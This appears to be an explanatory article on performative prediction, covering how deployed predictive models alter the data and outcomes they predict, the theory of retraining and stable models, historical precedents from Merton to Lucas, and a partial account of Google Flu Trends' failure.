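# When Deployed Predictive Models Change the World They Predict, and How to Detect It

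## How can a prediction change what it predicts?

Performative prediction is prediction that influences its own target, either the outcome itself or the data that describe it. The usual example is a bank that uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of default, or failure to repay. When the estimate is high, the bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk. The higher rate increases the monthly payments, which causes some borrowers to default who would otherwise have repaid. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, opens with this example.

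In a hypothetical example, 12 of 100 loan applicants would default at a bank's standard interest rate, but the bank's model puts their risk at 20 percent. The bank therefore charges them a higher rate, and 20 of them default. The prediction matches the result exactly, and the bank's loan records don't show that its own pricing caused eight of the defaults.

### The basic terms

A predictive model takes in features, which are facts about a case such as income and existing debt, and returns a prediction, such as a 20 percent chance of default. The outcome, or label, is what then happens, recorded as 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if the borrower repays. Developers fit the model to training data, which are past cases, such as 10,000 old loans of which 1,000 ended in default. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model receives after deployment. For example,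 the distribution has shifted if one in ten applicants was self-employed in the old loans and three in ten are now.

Operators judge such a model mainly on its calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 20 of 100 borrowers with a predicted risk of 20 percent should default. Discrimination is the ability to rank cases that have the outcome above cases that do not. If two borrowers default and three repay, there are six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. A model that assigns the defaulter the higher risk in five of the six pairs has a discrimination of 5/6, or 0.83. A tie counts as half a success, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. A model can have one property without the other. For example, if 10 percent of all borrowers default, a model that gives everyone a 10 percent risk is perfectly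 calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5 because every pair is tied.

### Shift from outside and shift from the model

A deployed model can cause distribution shift, although much shift happens for other reasons. If the share of a hospital's patients over 75 rises from 20 to 30 percent because the local population is ageing, the model has played no part. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a triage system, which sorts patients by urgency and may alter who arrives and when. In that case, the mix of patients changes while the link between symptoms and illness stays the same. A model that predicts which discharged patients will soon be back in hospital can also change the link between patients' features and the outcome. If staff follow up the high-risk patients and keep them well, the features that used to be associated with readmission no longer are.

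Whether a shift came from the model or from an ageing population depends on what would have happened if the operator had never deployed the model. Hospital records show only what happened with the model in use, so they seldom settle the cause on their own, and both causes can act at once. The cause matters because it affects whether refitting the model will help. Refitting on recent patients deals with ageing, at least until the population changes again. If the model caused the shift, deploying the refitted model shifts the data again, and Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the operator soon faces the same problem.

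### Four routes from the model back to its data

A prediction changes what it predicts most directly when people act on it and their actions make the predicted event more or less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an everyday example of each. A video platform displays a video prominently because its model predicts that the visitor will like it, and the prominent placement makes a click more likely, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. A traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up, which makes the prediction self-negating.

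Self-fulfilling predictions can raise a model's measured accuracy. Add to the bank's 100 overrated applicants another 100 whose true risk is also 12 percent, whom the model rates correctly and who pay the standard rate. At the same interest rate, the two groups would default equally often, so the model's ranking of one above the other would be no better than chance, a discrimination of 0.50. The surcharge raises defaults in the first group to 20 percent while the second stays at 12, which makes the ranking correct and lifts measured discrimination to about 0.57. But the figures do not always improve. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a model that underestimates risk because of the surcharge. If 20 percent was the right figure at the standard rate, the more expensive loans might raise defaults to 28 percent, and the model would be visibly miscalibrated. They suggest that the bank might fix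 this by making the interest rate one of the model's inputs.

Self-negating predictions lower a model's measured performance, and may lower it most when the model is most useful. Suppose a hospital's model correctly gives 100 patients a 40 percent risk of readmission and another 100 a 10 percent risk, so that its discrimination is 0.70. Nurses then visit the high-risk patients and reduce their readmissions from 40 to 10. Discrimination drops to 0.50 and the model appears to overstate the high-risk group's risk fourfold, even though its use prevented 30 of the 50 expected readmissions.

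People can also change their features to get a better prediction, which is called strategic classification. Borrowers who learn what improves their scores may adjust their payment patterns before they apply. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success, and Fybish and Susnjak mention a patient who exaggerates symptoms at discharge to get follow-up care. Such changes usually lower the model's measured accuracy. Suppose 100 applicants with low card balances have a 5 percent default rate, and another 100 people with a 15 percent risk pay down their cards for a month to look the same. The low-balance group now has 20 defaults among 200 borrowers, or 10 percent, where the model predicts 5 percent. If the new habits last and make the borrowers safer, measured accuracy can stay the same because outcomes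 change along with the features. When accuracy does fall, the drop appears late because a loan can take a year or more to default.

Selective labels are a different matter, because nobody's behaviour has to change. The term refers to outcomes that an organisation records only for the cases a decision selected. A bank that approves 600 of 1,000 applicants learns whether those 600 repay and learns nothing about the other 400. If 340 of the 400 would have repaid, the bank has made 340 mistakes that cannot enter any accuracy figure. Calibration on the approved loans stays level. (Discrimination among them may look poorer than it would across all applicants, since the bank has already turned away the cases that were easiest to rank.)

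With selective labels, retraining also corrects errors in only one direction. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 20 percent. If the model predicts a 10 percent risk for a group whose true risk is 25 percent, the group gets loans, and its defaults lead the next round of training to correct the estimate. But a group with a true risk of 10 percent and a predicted risk of 25 percent gets no loans, so there is no repayment data to correct its score. Fybish and Susnjak describe a related loop in which a population's share of the training data shrinks each round and, in the extreme, disappears.

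Finally, the model's output may become training data. This happens when staff confirm a suggested label with a click, or when text from a language model ends up on web pages that developers later collect. Suppose a model sorts documents correctly 80 percent of the time, and reviewers accept half of its suggestions unread and label the other half carefully. The recorded labels then match the model's in all of the unread half and 80 percent of the rest, so measured accuracy is 90 percent, because the operator is partly comparing the model with itself. Accuracy would still be 80 percent if measured against labels that people produced independently, and it would fall if later versions of the model learned the earlier one's mistakes.

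### Why the decay can be silent

Silent decay is a deployed model's loss of usefulness that the operator's routine accuracy figures do not show. The four routes make it possible because accuracy figures compare predictions with recorded outcomes, and acting on a prediction can change the outcome or keep it from being recorded. To know whether the model still helps, the bank would need to know what its borrowers would have done at another interest rate and what its rejected applicants would have done with a loan.

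Several effects can also cancel each other out. If strategic applicants push the default rate in one score band from 10 to 14 percent, and reminder calls to the same borrowers bring it back to 10, calibration does not change even though the score no longer means what it did. Retraining may not reveal the problem either. It can settle on a performatively stable model, which further retraining would leave unchanged because the model already fits the data it causes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a model to an echo chamber because the data it causes never provide evidence against it, even when a better model exists.

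Even so, a falling figure is not a reliable sign of harm, as the hospital example showed. The figure can fall or stay level whether the model helps or harms.

### Earlier versions of the problem

Economists and sociologists encountered this problem long before anyone trained a model on web data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that changed what it forecast. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make forecasting possible.

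The sociologist Robert Merton named this phenomenon in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and illustrated it with a parable set in 1932. The Last National Bank is solvent, but a rumour that it is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it. The prophet then cites the collapse as proof of having been right all along, and Merton called the result "a reign of error." His definition is narrower than current usage because it requires the belief to be false at first. In a footnote, he gave the name "suicidal prophecy" to the opposite case, in which a prediction makes itself false.

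Merton's main concern was racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Exclusion closed most other jobs to those workers, so many took work from employers whose staff were on strike. As evidence that exclusion led to strikebreaking, Merton pointed to industries whose unions had begun to admit Black workers, where Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared. The membership rolls of the unions that still excluded Black workers could not have provided this evidence, because they didn't show what happened when a union changed its decision.

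Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in the same year, concluded that a forecaster who knows people will react to a forecast can still publish a correct one. There seemed to be an infinite regress, because people would react to any figure adjusted for their reaction, which would then need adjusting again. Grunberg and Modigliani considered market prices, and Simon considered elections, where a poll may draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the trailing candidate (an underdog effect).

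Simon's argument can be shown on a graph. The horizontal axis is the published forecast of a candidate's vote share, from 0 to 100 percent, and the vertical axis is the share the candidate then receives. On the diagonal, the two are equal. The curve of voters' responses must start on or above the diagonal, since no share is below 0, and end on or below it, since no share exceeds 100. If the curve has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true after publication. For example, a candidate might stand to win 60 percent with no published forecast, but lose half a point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50. Publishing a forecast of 60 percent would then produce a result of 55 percent, but a forecast of about 56.7 percent would come true.

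In this example, a forecaster who kept adjusting the forecast would converge on one that comes true, but the theorem does not require convergence. If voters reacted three times as strongly, publishing 60 would yield 45, and publishing 45 would yield 67.5. Each correction would be larger than the last, yet a forecast of 54 would still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani made the general point in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), replying to a philosopher who had thought their result depended on the adjustments converging.

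Even when a correct public forecast exists, the forecaster may never find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) notes that finding it requires knowing the whole response curve, including how far people will believe the forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that in a market economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. The cosmologist John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter that the fixed-point theorem does not apply to discrete things such as choices. In an election with millions of voters, each choice changes the result so little that this hardly matters in practice. It does matter for a yes-or-no announcement. If drivers avoid any road reported on the radio as jammed and flock to any road reported as clear, neither report can be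 correct.

A forecast that comes true may still be a bad one to publish. In Merton's parable, a rumour that a bank would fail came true, but a trusted forecast that it would survive would have come true as well. Palacio-Vera finds that where people mostly do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a public forecast can be correct even when no correct private forecast (one that nobody hears) is possible. In such cases, a forecaster's success is better evidence of their influence than of their understanding.

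In the 1970s, discussion shifted from forecasts to policy. Speaking about the new doctrine of monetary targets at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. He later described this as a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may have been real but dependent on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Goodhart's law covers much of performative prediction, especially the strategic borrowers, but not drivers who crowd a recommended road because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues observe, those drivers are not manipulating any measure.

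Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), explained why such regularities give way. The equations of an economic model summarise people's decision rules, those rules depend on the policy people expect, and so a change of policy changes the equations. His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to fall when inflation rises. Simplified, his version is

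output above trend = *a* × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose *a* is 0.5, so each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output 0.5 percent above trend. If people expect 2 percent inflation and get 4 percent, output that year is 1 percent above trend. A statistician with data from many such years will find that higher inflation reliably comes with higher output. But if the government makes 4 percent inflation permanent, people come to expect it, and output returns to trend.

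Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well over a few quarters. He attributed part of that success to forecasters' habit of lowering an equation's constant term by the average error when its predictions had run too high for several periods. This adjustment kept short-term errors small while the underlying relationship drifted, so Lucas concluded that short-term accuracy was no evidence about what a new policy would do. Similarly, a bank that refits its default model every quarter may keep its errors on each quarter's loans small, but it still does not know how its borrowers would behave at a different interest rate.

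## What does theory say about retraining a model on data it has influenced?

Retraining means fitting a model again on data gathered while the previous version was in use. Suppose a bank refits its default model every quarter. It uses each version to set interest rates, the rates affect who defaults, and the defaults become data for the next version. It isn't obvious that this process ever settles on one model, or that such a model would be a good one.

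*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field, showed that repeated retraining converges when the data respond weakly enough to the model. It then ends up near the model with the lowest error, though seldom exactly on it. Several papers from 2026 study stronger responses. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, later wrote a survey of the field.

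### Distribution maps and performative risk

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, such as the weight a credit model gives to existing debt. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution, and the goal of training is to find the θ with the lowest average error on it. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that will arise if the operator deploys the model with parameters θ. For a strict credit model, data from D(θ) contain few loans, many of them at high interest rates, and include the defaults those rates cause. The bank has data from D(θ) only for the models it has used.

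The loss, written ℓ(z; θ), measures the model's error on one case z, for example as the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it causes:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that it would itself cause if deployed. A deployed model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that the deployed model causes. An operator can therefore check stability by retraining once on that data and seeing whether the model changes, but checking optimality would require knowing the whole distribution map.

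### A coin that responds to predictions

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a feature X, which is either 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the coin then lands heads with probability

1/2 + μX + εθX.

Here μ is the part of the bias that the feature explains by itself, and ε is the feedback strength, or how much the outcome changes when the prediction changes by one unit. If μ and ε are both 0.2, then when X is 1 and the model predicts 50 percent, the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. Every 10 percentage points added to the prediction add 2 percentage points to that frequency.

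If a developer fits the model to tosses made before anyone published predictions, θ is 0.2 and the model predicts a 70 percent chance of heads when X is 1. Once the model is in use, the frequency of heads rises to 74 percent. Retraining on the new tosses gives θ = 0.24, which raises the frequency to 74.8 percent, and the next round gives θ = 0.248. θ converges to 0.25, where the model predicts 75 percent and the coin lands heads 75 percent of the time. In general, the stable value is μ/(1 − ε), but the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.333 here.

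| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when X = 1 | Actual frequency | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Performatively stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has the lowest error even though it is miscalibrated. With squared loss, the average error is the coin's unpredictability plus the square of the gap between prediction and frequency. The unpredictability is p(1 − p) for a coin that lands heads with probability p. The stable model has no gap, so its error is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The optimal model's exaggerated predictions make the coin more lopsided, which reduces its unpredictability to 0.1789. The gap adds only 0.0044, for a total error of 0.1833.

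Retraining also leads away from the optimum. Suppose the operator happens to deploy θ = 0.333. The model predicts too many heads, so retraining on the tosses lowers θ to 0.267, which cuts the error on those tosses from 0.1833 to 0.1789. Deploying the new model makes the coin less lopsided, and the error rises to 0.1860, higher than before the update. The next version has an error of 0.1858 on the existing tosses and 0.1872 in use. Every update reduces the error on the latest data but slightly increases the error in use. An operator who noticed the rise would probably blame an outside change and retrain again.

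Real populations take time to respond to a new model, unlike the coin, which responds at once. Kehrenberg and colleagues estimate that traffic adjusts to a new navigation model within hours, whereas borrowers may need years to learn how a new credit model works. In some extensions of the theory, only part of the population responds in each round. If half of it does, retraining the coin model gives 0.2, 0.22, 0.232 and 0.239, and approaches the same 0.25 more slowly.

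### Learning and steering

A model can achieve a low performative risk by fitting the data as they are or by turning them into data that are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. If an operator replaces a model φ with a model θ, the new performative risk is

PR(θ) = (loss of θ on D(φ)) + (loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)).

The operator can reduce the first bracket by learning, and the second is the effect of steering. When the operator of the coin model moves from the stable 0.25 to the optimal 0.333, the loss on the old tosses rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944. The change in the coin then lowers the loss by 0.0111, to 0.1833.

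"Optimal" here means only that the model has the lowest error, and a low error can be a bad sign. Suppose μ is 0, so the feature has no bearing on the coin, the feedback strength is 0.6, and θ can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.6, so θ approaches 0, where the model predicts a 50 percent chance of heads for every toss. This stable model is calibrated and correctly treats the feature as irrelevant, but its error of 0.25 is the highest in the range. The model with θ = 0.5 has the lowest error, 0.20. It predicts heads with certainty when X is 1 and tails with certainty when X is −1, and its predictions come true 80 percent of the time because people act on them. If X stood for a borrower's neighbourhood and heads for default, the optimal model would have made neighbourhood a predictor of default when it wasn't one before.

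Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that earlier work contains worst cases of this kind, where stable models have the highest possible performative risk. They ask what conditions would make stable models optimal. In the case of the irrelevant feature, though, most people would want the stable model.

An operator's ability to steer people depends on how much power it has over them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure this by "performative power", the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by any available action. If the most drastic change a navigation company could make to its routes would add ten minutes to one in five drivers' journeys and not affect the rest, its performative power over journey times is two minutes. Under some regularity conditions, the most a firm can gain by steering is a constant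 times its performative power, so a firm with none can only learn. They compare such a firm to a small seller that has to accept the market price. In a simple model of competition, a monopolist has the most performative power, and two firms with interchangeable services have none. Few borrowers who need a loan this week would regard all lenders as interchangeable, so real lenders presumably fall somewhere in between.

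### When retraining converges

The main theorem in Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining must reach a stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a slightly simpler form, which involves three quantities.

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. The theorem measures movement by the earth mover's distance, the average distance by which one would have to shift the cases to turn one dataset into the other. If 2 borrowers in 100 switch from repaying (0) to defaulting (1) and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.02. If a parameter change of 0.1 caused the switch, ε is at least 0.2.
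- γ, the strong convexity, is the minimum curvature of the loss. A graph of the loss against θ that looks like a steep bowl has a large γ, and a straight line has a γ of 0. With a large γ, the data pin down the best θ firmly.
- β, the smoothness, is the most that the slope of the loss can change when one case moves by one unit. With a small β, a change in the data has little effect on which θ looks best.

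If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. For the coin, γ and β are both 2, so the factor is 0.2, which matches the distances of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002 from the stable value.

The proof compares the results of retraining from two different models. Suppose banks A and B have the same kind of customers and deploy models θ and φ, respectively. Each bank then retrains on its own data, producing G(θ) for bank A and G(φ) for bank B. By the definition of ε, the two banks' data differ by at most ε times the distance between θ and φ. By the definition of β, the slope of the average loss at any given point differs between the two datasets by at most εβ times that distance.

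At G(φ), the slope is zero on bank B's data, because that is where bank B's loss is lowest. On bank A's data, the slope at the same point is therefore at most εβ times the distance between θ and φ. But strong convexity means that the slope on bank A's data grows by at least γ for every unit of distance from bank A's own minimum, G(θ). It follows that

distance between G(θ) and G(φ) ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance between θ and φ.

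If εβ/γ is less than 1, a round of retraining always brings two models closer together. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining then converges to the same model from every starting point, and further retraining leaves that model unchanged.

Retraining can fail when any of these conditions is not met. In one of the paper's examples, the model makes a single prediction θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The drivers who avoid any road reported as jammed behave like this. If the operator deploys 1, the outcome is 0. Retraining then gives 0, the outcome becomes 1, and the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. No stable model exists. Each new version fits the latest data perfectly but, once deployed, has the largest possible squared error, 1, whereas always predicting 0.5 would give an error of 0.25. Jumps in the response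 can occur wherever an institution acts on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo mention schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold.

Another of the paper's examples has no jump, but its loss has no curvature. The loss is y × θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals ε times the deployed θ. Deploying any positive θ makes the outcomes positive, so the loss on them is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying that model makes the outcomes negative, so the loss is then lowest at θ = 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 for any positive ε, however small, because a loss without curvature is lowest at one end of the range whenever the outcomes are not zero.

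Another theorem bounds the distance between a stable model and an optimal one by 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. The bound shrinks as the feedback weakens, so a bank whose model barely affects its borrowers can rely on retraining to get close to the optimum. When the feedback is stronger, the bound can be loose. For the coin with μ = 0.2 and θ between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.4 and the true gap is 0.083. For the coin with the irrelevant feature, the bound is 0.6, which is wider than the whole range of models.

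The convergence condition is harder to meet when several operators share a population. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2023 result by Narang and colleagues, in which each operator has its own value of εβ/γ and the square root of the sum of the squared values must be less than 1. A single bank with a value of 0.6 meets the condition, but four such banks lending to the same people have a combined value of 1.2, so the theorem no longer guarantees convergence for any of them.

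### Strong feedback

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that on real platforms the model's influence is too large to treat as a small correction. He assumes that the average outcome for a case is s + k f, where f is the prediction, k is the feedback strength, and s is the stable signal, the part of the outcome the model does not influence. In his example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and most prominently displays the videos with the highest predictions. The part of the watch time due to a video's quality is s, and the part due to its promin
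ence is k f.

At each retraining, the operator minimises the squared error plus a penalty, δ times the square of the prediction, which discourages large predictions. The best new prediction is then

f(t+1) = (s + k f(t)) / (1 + δ).

If a video has a stable signal of 3 minutes and a feedback strength of 1.5, an operator who starts from a prediction of 0 and retrains without a penalty gets predictions of 3, then 7.5, then 14.25 minutes. The predictions grow without limit because each minute added to the prediction adds a minute and a half of watching. With a penalty of δ = 1, the first three predictions are 1.5, 2.6 and 3.5 minutes, and later ones level off at 6. In general, retraining converges whenever k lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and the limit is s/(1 + δ − k), or 2s in this example.

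The outcome at that point is s + 1.5 × 2s = 4s, so visitors watch for 12 minutes. A second video with a stable signal of 1 minute gets a prediction of 2 minutes and an outcome of 4. The model gets the order and proportion of the two videos right, which is what Hardt means by the direction of the stable signal, but the scale is wrong, because its predictions are half of what people watch and twice the stable signal. An operator who tracked only discrimination would see a perfect ranking and miss the scale error, although comparing predicted and actual watch times would show it immediately.

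Developers normally use such a penalty to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it works by adding curvature. With squared loss, the penalty raises γ/β from 1 to 1 + δ, so the condition of the 2020 theorem can hold even when feedback is strong. However, the limit is not a stable model for the original, unpenalised loss. Hardt gives a formula for converting one into the other, but it is of little use in this example because, with k = 1.5, the only stable prediction is s/(1 − k) = −2s, a negative watch time.

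When k is below 1, retraining converges without a penalty. Hardt considers a click that is 90 percent due to the display ranking and 10 percent due to the item's quality, and concludes that repeated retraining eventually settles on quality. In the formula, s is a tenth of the quality q and k is 0.9, so the limit is 0.1q/(1 − 0.9) = q. Each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 22 rounds to remove nine tenths of the original error.

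This result depends on k being the same for every item. Suppose two videos both have a stable signal of 1 minute, but the first has a feedback strength of 0.9 and the second 0.8. Retraining settles on 10 minutes for the first and 5 for the second, although their quality is equal. Hardt derives the formula for uneven feedback and acknowledges that the limit may then point in a different direction from the stable signal. Videos probably don't all respond equally to promotion. When feedback is strong, small differences in k have large effects, so a retrained ranking may partly reflect which items respond most to being ranked highly.

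His proofs also require every kind of case to keep appearing in the data, however rarely. A bank with selective labels breaks this requirement if it refuses everyone above a certain predicted risk. Where the requirement does hold and neither s nor k changes over time, three successive versions of the model are enough to calculate k. (Hardt extends the argument to language models trained partly on generated text, with fresh human text as the stable signal.)

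### Stable models that nobody can find

Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model exists under fairly mild conditions: the loss is convex, the parameters have a limited range, and the data respond without jumps. But a stable model can exist without anyone being able to find it, as with the forecasts of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon. Farina and Perdomo report a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues, in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, that finding a stable model is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ is greater than 1, even if the loss is smooth and strongly convex. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method for finding it, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by departing alone, is also PPAD-complete. Unless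 every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly, no retraining schedule can reliably find a stable model in a reasonable time when the feedback is strong and the model has many parameters.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the operator choose at random among several models. Their method relies on regret, which is the operator's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss that the best single model, chosen in hindsight, would have had on the same data. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. When the loss is convex, one example is gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each case.

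Suppose the operator runs such an algorithm for T rounds, keeps all T versions of the model, and picks one at random for each new case. The theorem states that this mixture is stable to within the average regret, meaning that no single model would have had an expected loss lower by more than that amount on the data the mixture causes. The theorem assumes nothing about how people respond to predictions, because no-regret algorithms work even against an opponent who sees the current model and then picks the worst possible case. A population's reactions can be no more harmful than that opponent's choices.

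In the example that alternated between 1 and 0, suppose the operator fits each version to all the outcomes so far instead of only the latest one. The first six predictions are then 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4, and later ones approach 0.5. The squared loss approaches 0.25, whereas ordinary retraining had a loss of 1 in every round. In this case, 0.5 is also the optimal prediction.

The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. For gradient descent on a convex loss, the average regret shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so making the mixture ten times more stable takes a hundred times as many rounds. Each round requires deploying a new version and observing an outcome from it, and loan outcomes arrive slowly. A second 2026 paper by the same two authors covers finding stable mixtures with few deployments.

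Farina and Perdomo conclude that common learning algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops. This is true in the sense that the operator ends up with no reason to switch models, but the feedback may already have caused harm by then. The bank described earlier predicted a 20 percent risk for applicants whose risk at the standard rate was 12 percent, charged them more, and saw 20 percent default. Its prediction was stable. A prediction of 12 percent at the standard rate would also have been stable, with fewer defaults and a lower squared error (0.106 instead of 0.160). Both can be stable because the feedback is strong. Defaults rose by 8 points when the prediction rose by 8, which is a feedback strength of 1, and the 2020 theorem guarantees a single stable model only when the strength is below 1. Neither the definition of stability nor retraining favours the better prediction.

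### Tests on real systems

Researchers have hardly begun to test whether real feedback is weak enough for the 2020 theorem to apply. In their February 2026 survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues write that they know of no one who has collected a distribution map by deploying different models in the real world and recording the data that followed. The reasons they give are that such an experiment would cover only the models tried, could be expensive or unethical, and would produce results tied to one model design, since θ means something different in another.

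Most experiments take a real, fixed dataset and add an assumed rule for how people react. Perdomo and colleagues established this approach by simulating loan applicants who adjust their features. Such experiments can confirm that retraining converges when ε is small, but they can't measure how small ε is in practice, because the experimenters choose it. The few studies that use data from real deployments mostly concern settings where a prediction changes the outcome but not the features. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite one example, in which researchers tested whether the predictions of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout had an effect.

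Some of the assumptions do not fit current practice. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so the original theorem does not cover most large models. In their survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a later version by Mofakhami and colleagues that requires the loss to be convex only in the model's outputs, a condition that neural networks meet much more easily. In this version, people respond to the model's predictions, whereas the original lets the data depend on the exact parameter values, which few borrowers will ever see. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that reaching a stable model can take many rounds with many samples in each, which they consider feasible only where samples are easy to obtain, as in a simulation.

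*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a pilot can reveal about this feedback before a model is deployed widely. In one example, an employment agency predicts which job seekers will be out of work for a long time and gives them priority for training. The agency tries the model in Bavaria and wants to know how well the model will do across Germany. In the worst case, the people in the pilot behave as predicted and the wider population does the opposite, so the pilot data make the model look better than it is.

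Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on the resulting error and illustrate them with German labour market records from 1975 to 2017. The limits depend partly on the share of people in the pilot whose data the predictions changed. They become looser as the agency assigns more people to training, so a pilot gives less assurance about models with larger effects on people's prospects.

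## Why did Google Flu Trends go wrong?

Google Flu Trends was a public service that used people's Google searches to estimate how much flu was going around. Google launched it in the United States in November 2008, extended it to 29 countries and closed it in August 2015. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the figures that the model was meant to match, so outsiders could check its American estimates week by week, which is rare for a deployed model. The service missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, and in January 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's figure.

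Google Flu Trends went wrong mainly because the link between searches and illness changed while the model stayed the same. There is little evidence that the flu estimates altered what people searched for, so the case is a weak example of performative prediction. It clearly illustrates silent decay, because the estimates ran too high for about two years before Google replaced the model, yet their correlation with the official figures stayed high throughout.

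### How the model worked

Each week, nearly 3,000 American healthcare providers tell the CDC how many of their patients have a flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The CDC publishes the result as a percentage of all visits, one to two weeks later. Google wanted to produce the same percentage within about a day.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, explain the method. They took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and calculated each one's share of all searches, by week and region. They tested every search on its own to see how closely its share followed the percentage of flu visits in nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million small models. Then they added up the best searches, starting from the top of the ranking, and checked each total against weeks they had held back.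 The total of the top 45 did best. Finally, they fitted one equation to 1,152 data points, from 128 weeks in each of the nine regions:

log-odds of a flu visit = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds of a flu search.

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. β₀ and β₁ are constants estimated from the data. If β₁ were 1, doubling the odds that a search was about flu would double the estimated odds that a doctor's visit was about flu, for example raising the estimated share of such visits from 2 percent to almost 4 percent. The equation has no other input, so an extra flu search had the same effect on the estimate whether the person searching was sick or healthy.

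Over 42 later weeks not used to fit the model, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Ginsberg and colleagues still warned that "panic and concern among healthy individuals" might inflate the estimates in a pandemic, and that the recall of a popular cold remedy could cause a false alarm.

### From the 2009 pandemic to the 2015 closure

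The first serious test came within six months of the service's launch. In late April 2009, a new strain of H1N1 flu caused an outbreak in Queens, New York, and flu-like illness rose across much of the country. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the service's estimates with official records. In the worst week, 14.3 percent of emergency department visits in New York City were for flu-like illness, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4 percent.

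Researchers from Google and the CDC reported that people made fewer searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia during the pandemic than expected from past winters, and that these searches made up 48 percent of the model's search volume (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*). Searches for "symptoms of flu" kept pace with the illness. The time of year may also have mattered, since people who catch flu in May may not search for the same things as people who catch it in January.

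In September 2009, Google switched to a new model fitted partly to data from the pandemic's first months. It used about 160 searches, only 11 of them from the old model. Searches about flu symptoms made up 69 percent of the volume, up from 8 percent, and 72 percent of the searches contained the word "flu", up from 14 percent. The new model tracked the autumn wave closely nationally, but the new searches may have made it more sensitive to news, because a healthy person who hears about flu on television is more likely to look up flu than bronchitis.

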